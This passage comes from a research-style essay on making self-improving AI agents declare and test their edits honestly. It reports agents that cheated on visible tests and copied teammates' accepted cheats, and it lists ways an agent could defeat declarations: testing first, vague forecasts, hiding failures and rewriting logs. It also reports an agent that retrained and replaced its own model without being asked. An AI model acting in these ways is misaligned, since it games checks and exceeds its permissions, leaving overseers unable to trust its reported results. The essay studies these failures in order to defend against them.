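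Keeping old declarations on file may also spread gaming, since agents can copy the cheats they find there. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On new problems, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

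These agents shared a record with teammates, whereas an editing agent reads a record of earlier edits to its own harness, but the situations are similar enough to be worrying. Later versions could learn to exploit the grader from a manifest that clearly explains how an earlier edit did it, even if the verdict on that edit was negative. Loops that keep old code already carry some of this risk. The designers could keep gamed edits in the permanent record for people to inspect, but remove them from the history that the editing agent reads.

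### Evaluators that improve with the agent

Another remedy is to make the test harder to game as the agent improves. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue that self-improving agents may reward-hack a fixed evaluation, and that such an evaluation eventually stops distinguishing good agents from better ones. Their system therefore improves some of its evaluators along with the agents. This appears to conflict with preregistration, which depends on the measure staying the same.

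The system divides a run into epochs. Within an epoch, it freezes each evaluator, such as a model that reviews scientific papers, and uses it to score every agent. Meanwhile, it develops candidate evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper review, the anchor consists of past decisions to accept or reject papers. At the end of the epoch, the best candidate replaces the current evaluator if it scores higher on the anchor. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

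To avoid promoting a lucky rival, the system uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy instead of the raw figure. If an evaluator has been right *S* times and wrong *F* times, this estimate is a low percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*).

The 5th percentile is about 0.53 for an evaluator that was right on 8 of 10 examples and about 0.73 for one that was right on 80 of 100. Iacob and colleagues also show that if every accuracy estimate is within *η* of the truth, replacing an evaluator with the rival that has the highest estimate can lower the true accuracy by at most 2*η*.

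In one experiment, the system improved a coding agent together with a model that reviewed its code. The agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with fixed evaluation. That search evaluated agents with tests alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a reviewer from the benefit of improving one.

In the work on scientific papers, a reviewer developed by the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones, a bias that an AI writer could exploit. After each replacement, the new system collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29 to 31% of AI-written ones. It was less accurate on the anchor than the lenient reviewer, partly because human reviewers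 had accepted half of the anchor papers.

The AI writers improved too, at least by the system's standards. Average acceptance by a panel of four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. But individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, and no human reviewed the papers. The writer may have produced better papers or just become better at producing what AI reviewers accept.

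Declarations can still work in such a system if each one names the evaluator that will judge it and the loop checks the result before the epoch ends. A prediction that acceptance will rise to 30% under one reviewer can't be tested under a stricter one. The rule for replacing evaluators also has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise a loop could change evaluators whenever the results were disappointing, which would be outcome switching on a larger scale. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids this by setting both the timing and the replacement rule beforehand. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explain that the gaps between replacements grow over the run, for example by doubling each time. With doubling, a run of 1,000 evaluations has only about ten opportunities for replacement.

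An evaluator that changes can also be gamed, because the agents and evaluators share much of their code. In the two coding experiments, 83% and 90% of the accepted edits changed code that both used. An edit could therefore improve an agent's work and also make a future evaluator more lenient toward it. The anchor guards against this only as far as its examples reveal the leniency. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor also limits what the evaluators can learn to measure. If the human reviewers whose decisions make up the anchor overlooked a kind of error, an evaluator that catches it scores no better on the anchor, and an AI writer can keep making it.

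## What would make a declaration binding

An agent can obey a rule requiring it to declare its edits and still defeat the rule's purpose. It can run the test before writing the declaration, or write one that hardly any result could contradict. It can declare many edits and report only the ones that worked. It can also alter the record, or change itself in a way the rule does not cover. Designers can make each of these harder, but every remedy has a drawback, and most use up test tasks.

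### Testing first and declaring afterwards

A loop can block the official test until the declaration is in read-only storage, but an agent with a copy of the tasks may already have run them. Even careful researchers find it hard to record everything before testing starts. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before their first run, but archived their analysis script ten minutes later, when 16 of 336 runs had finished.

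The proposal by Thomas and colleagues, described earlier, prevents this in studies that use language models as instruments, because the confirming test runs on a model that does not yet exist when the researcher registers. The registration has to define the eligible future models precisely enough that an outsider can tell whether a new release qualifies. It also has to state how the researcher will handle unreadable answers, and when the researcher may give up on a model and move to the next.

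The team used two test tasks, the search for AI-written peer reviews and a comparison of food diary entries. In the second, models judged which of two consecutive days in a person's diary had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a researcher whose models chose it in at least 53% of cases could wrongly claim that a diet program had worked. Switching to the next model would have blocked 17 of 23 successful manipulations (73.9%) in the first task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the second. The team then registered its own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

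The diary result is less impressive because the threshold was low. A fair coin flipped 100 times, once for each pair of days, would reach it by landing heads at least 53 times in 31% of trials. In the published results, 44 of 184 valid combinations of model and settings (24%) crossed the threshold. Of the combinations that had worked on one model, 27% worked on the next. Waiting for the next model therefore removed almost all the advantage of having searched for a good combination, but it could not lower the success rate below that of an arbitrary combination. In the peer-review task, about 12% of all valid combinations crossed the threshold, compared with about 26% of those that had worked on the previous model, so some prompts kept part of their advantage.

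A researcher who registered the most promising manipulation would still have failed at least 60% of the time. Using a newer model without committing first would have helped much less, because four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result with at least one of the 11 combinations.

The median wait for a new model was about ten days and the mean was 14.5. At the mean wait, a loop that tested 80 edits one after another would take more than three years. A self-improvement loop can instead make its declaration about tasks that nobody has written yet. The benchmark SWE-rebench, for example, adds new bug reports every month. *VERSE* used reports released up to February 2026 to improve and select harnesses, then tested them on 108 reports from March and 107 from July. Its best harness solved 42.3% of the March reports and 37.7% of the July reports, while the strongest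 alternatives solved 39.2% and 29.3%. The agent can still try any number of drafts on old tasks, because only the confirming test has to come after the declaration.

The supply of new tasks limits this remedy, because a hundred reports a month is barely enough to test one edit. New tasks may also differ from old ones. The earlier reports in *VERSE*'s experiment all concerned Python projects, but only 20 of the 107 from July did. The old version's past score is then no longer a fair comparison, so the loop has to run both versions on the same new tasks.

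An easier substitute is to draw tasks at random from a large hidden pool after the agent has submitted its edit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Statistical Gödel Machines* with an image classifier that they improved by changing its training settings. In the first round, the best candidate gained 11.7 points on the images used for development. They froze it, tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool, measured a gain of 11.9 points, and adopted it. In the second round, a gain of 0.4 points on the development images disappeared in the confirming test, so they kept the old version.

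### Vague and safe predictions

Human researchers often register plans too vague to violate, and an agent can do the same. A program can prevent the crudest cases by rejecting any prediction it cannot score from the harness's records. But it would have to accept "at least one of 100 tasks will newly pass", even though noise alone makes that nearly certain.

Asking for a probability with each prediction makes such emptiness visible. For a yes-or-no prediction, the Brier loss described earlier can be simplified to (*p* − *o*)², with a single stated probability *p* and an outcome *o* of 1 or 0. If the agent believes the true probability is *q* but reports *p*, it expects a loss of

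*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when the agent reports what it believes. An agent that thinks an edit has a 60% chance of success expects a loss of 0.24 if it reports 60%, and 0.33 if it reports 90%.

The second term measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the report. The agent can shrink it by predicting only events that are nearly certain. Correcting a typo in a comment will almost surely leave the score unchanged, so an agent that gives this a probability of 99% expects a loss of about 0.01. A redesign with an even chance of success has an expected loss of 0.25 even if the agent reports that chance honestly. If a low loss brings the agent any reward, such as a larger share of future tests, the agent has an incentive to make trivial corrections instead of attempting redesigns.

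Designers can compare each forecast with a baseline probability *b*, taken from the old version's record without looking at the edit. An honest agent then expects to beat the baseline by (*b* − *q*)². The corrected comment scores zero, because the baseline also predicts no change. Predicting a 60% chance of success on a task that the old version solves 10% of the time scores 0.25. But the agent also scores well for any other surprising change it can foresee, even a harmful one. An edit that is sure to break a task the old version solves 90% of the time would score 0.81. Designers can therefore use a scoring rule to judge how far to trust an agent's forecasts, but they have to base the reward for ambition on the measured improvement.

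Fixed rules can also make a weak declaration harmless. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), the model Kimi K3 proposes two edits per round and writes a condition for undoing each one. The loop applies these conditions in addition to its own rules, which reject an edit if, for example, the average score falls by more than 0.02 or the share of runs without a submission rises by 0.05. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing a condition that will never be triggered. But the fixed rules cover only the harms that the designers expected.

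### Dropping the failures

Thomas and colleagues consider the objection that a researcher could privately register many procedures and report only the one that worked. Registries for human researchers respond by blocking near-duplicates or by making every entry public after a delay.

A loop can be stricter because it runs the tests. Wu and colleagues give each confirming test a number before it produces any results, and that number cannot be reused, even if the test fails or the machine crashes. Each candidate in a round counts as a separate test, and restarting the program does not reset the count.

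Agents could also try to overturn failures by blaming the test. In the third of the seven cycles in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance*, an edit failed, and an investigation found that the integrity check had wrongly treated files that change in normal operation as fixed. The researcher corrected the check for later cycles, but left the failure on record and resumed from the version before the edit. This approach may reject a good edit, though the agent could resubmit it under a new number. Letting agents reopen old verdicts would be worse, because tests usually have some fault and agents would have an incentive to look for it.

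### Changes outside the record

An agent that can write to the whole log can alter an old entry and recompute the hashes, so at least the latest hash has to be stored where the agent cannot write. Wu and colleagues extend this protection to the evaluator, the test data, the acceptance rule and the count of tests. A change to any of these needs its own justification, because approval under the old rule is not evidence for the new one. They also checked that the model entering the second round was exactly the one that had passed the first. Without such a check, an agent could have one version tested and run another.

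An agent may also change a part of itself that nobody thought to cover. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent on a routine maintenance job that, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of the agent. A rule about harness edits would not have applied. The agent must not have permission to replace its own model, so that every such change goes through the gate.

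Locking everything is impossible, because an agent has to update its notes as it works. An agent could write "skip the slow tests" in its notes and behave differently from then on without editing any code. The loop can either erase notes between tasks, which removes whatever the agent has learned, or treat the notes that carry over as part of the version under test.

### Forty honest declarations

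Suppose an agent does none of these things. It declares 40 edits, tests each one once on new tasks, and reports every result. All 40 are useless, and each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless edit. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one edit gets through is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Declarations cannot lower this figure, because the agent has hidden nothing. ZayxShawn compares keep-if-better to p-hacking, but the gate proposed to replace it limits the chance of error in each decision but not across the whole run.

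The standard remedy is a shared error budget. If the designers want at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance and expect 40 tests, they can allow each test 0.125%. If they do not know how many tests there will be, they can give test number *k* the level

0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

These levels add up to 5% however long the run lasts. The first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the fortieth 0.003%.

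As the significance levels shrink, more good edits also fail. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a test limited to 512 observations would accept an edit with a small real benefit. Their test accepted it 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level left for the tenth test. No possible test at that stricter level could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time with the same number of observations. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar shrinking budget and acknowledges that its gate may keep rejecting edits indefinitely.

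Ordinary loops may not need such strictness. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With a shared budget, none did, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately at the 5% level also produced no false acceptances and took slightly fewer evaluations than the shared budget. When the method had to be more accurate, even the quick screening test made no mistakes.

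In another set of simulations, separate tests let a useless change through in 3.4 to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.2% or less for the shared budget. Nearly all the extra mistakes were changes that had no effect, and the runs with separate tests ended with better systems. The 87% figure therefore describes the worst case, in which every edit is useless and every test errs as often as its nominal level allows.

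A milder goal is to limit the share of accepted edits that are harmful. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, built a gate that becomes less strict as it accepts more edits, since one mistake among ten is a smaller share than one among two. They compared it with other gates on three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. Under keep-if-better, 45.6% of accepted edits were not improvements, compared with 2.8% under their gate. Two other gates limited the chance of any false acceptance in a run, but one accepted nothing and the other accepted only three edits out of 900.

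The final systems' scores differed much less than the error rates did. The average gain was 24.8 points with the new gate and 23.6 with keep-if-better, which suggests that later edits made up for most of the damage from bad ones. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the results, because the settings allowed up to 30% of accepted edits to lose ten points or more.

In this gate, a language model reads each proposed edit and the history of earlier ones, then assigns more of the error budget to the edits that look promising. It could also read each edit's declared cause and forecast. The guarantee holds even if the model judges badly, because it decides only how to divide a fixed total. The benefit may be small, since the final score was 44.9% with this allocation step and 43.8% without it, a difference within the noise.

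### Reusing held-out tasks

Few loops can supply new hidden tasks for every edit, but when tasks are reused, the agent learns a little from each verdict about which edits suit them. After enough verdicts, it can tailor its edits to those particular tasks without having seen them.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and separately Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, developed methods for revealing less about test data. Blum and Hardt designed theirs, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, so competitors don't see small gains that may be due to luck. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) builds on both methods, using a gate that shows the agent only whether its edit was accepted.

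The protection comes from counting. Suppose the loop tests *T* edits and replaces its hidden tasks after *k* acceptances. The agent can then have seen at most (*T* + 1)ᵏ different histories of verdicts. With 40 edits and five acceptances this is about 116 million, but the possible error grows only with the square root of the logarithm. If the agent learns nothing about the *N* hidden tasks except these verdicts, then with probability 1 − *δ* every measured gain is within

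√(2(*k* ln(*T* + 1) + ln(4*T*/*δ*)) / *N*)

of the true gain. To keep the error below 5 points with 95% confidence, the loop needs about 21,000 hidden tasks. By the corresponding formula for new tasks, it would need about 5,900 for each edit, or 236,000 in all. Reuse therefore saves more than 90% of the tasks. But with only 100 hidden tasks, the formula guarantees no more than that each measured gain is within 73 points of the truth.

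*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method that also returns only the verdict, and that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every accepted edit is a real improvement. Such guarantees have to cover the worst case, so they require a much larger margin than Hamm and Zhang needed in their simulations. With 100 new items for each kind of task, a margin of two standard errors was enough to keep the average from falling noticeably in at least 95% of their runs.

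This remedy conflicts with giving the agent detailed feedback on its declarations. An agent learns most from a verdict that lists which tasks it predicted correctly and which it didn't, but such a list reveals far more about hidden tasks than a single yes or no. *VERSE* gives its editing model the identifiers of the validation tasks that each edit fixed or broke, and warns that validation scores may therefore be too high. A loop can avoid the conflict by giving detailed verdicts only on tasks it will never again use as hidden tests.

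A small set of tasks that played no part in choosing edits is still valuable for checking the loop's overall progress. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 such tasks. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth of the resources the search required.

Designers could also restrict the edits themselves. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) requires the edited version to beat the old one by a margin and to stay under a cap on capacity. Capacity is roughly the variety of patterns a system could fit, so a cap limits how much it can memorize. But the proof assumes independent validation data, and capacity is hard to measure in a harness made of prose and code.

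### Predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers of medical devices face a similar problem when they update software that contains AI. A significant change may require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which slows down manufacturers that want to keep improving their software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can get changes approved in advance.

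*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, but other changes may still need one, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance itself is advice, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities."

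A change control plan covers kinds of changes and a declaration covers a single edit, so a self-modification loop could use both. The designers would approve certain kinds of edits and a test for each. The agent would declare each edit within those limits, and a person would have to approve any other edit. As with medical devices, most of the binding force would come from this approval requirement.

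If each version may be slightly worse than the last, a series of individually acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable loss of quality. Jean Feng and two colleagues call this bio-creep in a 2021 study of approval policies for medical software that learns, which Wu and colleagues cite. The same can happen in a loop that lets each edit lower the score on any one kind of task by 5 points. Ten accepted edits could lower the score on one kind of task by 50 points while the average keeps rising.

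Hamm and Zhang compare the score on each kind of task with its starting score or its best score so far. They had a small model repeatedly rewrite a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. In 13 of 30 runs without either check, at least one kind of problem fell more than 20 points below its starting score in a version that the loop put into use. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average score from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. None of these losses was visible in the final version, so testing only that version would have missed them. With either check, there were no such losses in 30 runs. Comparing only with the previous version also prevented them in 15 short runs, but it failed in 20 to 58% of runs in longer simulations with strong conflict between kinds of tasks.

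### A complete declaration

In an invented example, a coding agent finds that many of its repairs fix the reported bug but break other code that relied on the old behavior. It writes a tool that lists every place where a function is used, and adds an instruction to call the tool before changing a function. The designers allow ten tested edits in the run and a 5% chance of any false acceptance among them, so each test is allowed a 0.5% chance. After the agent files its declaration, the loop collects 100 new bug reports and runs the old and new versions of the agent once on each.

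| Line | Declared before the test | Probability | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | One new tool and one new line in the prompt | – | The version history shows the same two changes | Followed |
| Earlier trials | Three drafts, tried on six old reports | – | The harness log agrees | Followed |
| Procedure | One attempt per version; a crashed run is repeated once, then counts as a failure | – | Two runs crashed, and both repeats finished | Followed |
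| Improvement | More reports newly pass than newly fail, by a margin that a useless edit would reach at most 0.5% of the time | 60% | 16 newly pass, 3 newly fail | True, loss 0.16 |
| Cause | Of the reports where the old version broke something else, at least half now pass | 70% | 7 of 12 | True, loss 0.09 |
| Mechanism | In at least 80% of the newly passing reports, the agent called the tool before its first change | 90% | 13 of 16 | True, loss 0.01 |
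| Regressions | At most four reports newly fail | 75% | 3 | True, loss 0.06 |
| Side effect | The amount of text processed per report rises by at most 20% | 80% | It rises by 34% | False, loss 0.64 |
| Designers' rule | The share of runs without an answer rises by less than 5 points | – | From 2% to 3% | Met |

The edit passes both the improvement line and the designers' rule, so the loop keeps it. If the edit were useless, each of the 19 reports whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and 16 or more would change from failing to passing only 0.2% of the time. If 15 had changed to passing and four to failing, that probability would have been 1%, and the loop would have rejected the edit, although a single test at the 5% level would have accepted it. With 100 reports and a shared budget, only large improvements pass.

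The cause line is the best evidence for the agent's explanation. The old version might have solved some of those 12 reports on a second attempt, so the result needs a baseline. If past reruns show that it solves 20% of such reports the second time, six or more would pass by chance about 2% of the time. But only seven of the 16 newly passing reports belong to this group, so the agent cannot claim to have foreseen the other nine. It can look for a pattern in them and test it under its next declaration.

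The mechanism line, which predicted that the agent would call the tool, had the lowest loss but is the least informative. The prompt now includes an instruction to call the tool, so the agent was almost certain to call it whether or not the calls helped.

The average loss over the five forecasts is 0.19, slightly better than the 0.25 the agent would have received by answering 50% every time. Two-thirds of the total loss comes from its overconfidence about how much text it would have to process. The loop does not undo the edit because of this, but the designers now know that each report takes a third more text to process and can decide whether the improvement is worth the extra processing. Because the agent reads these verdicts, the 100 reports now count as old tasks, and the next declaration needs new reports.
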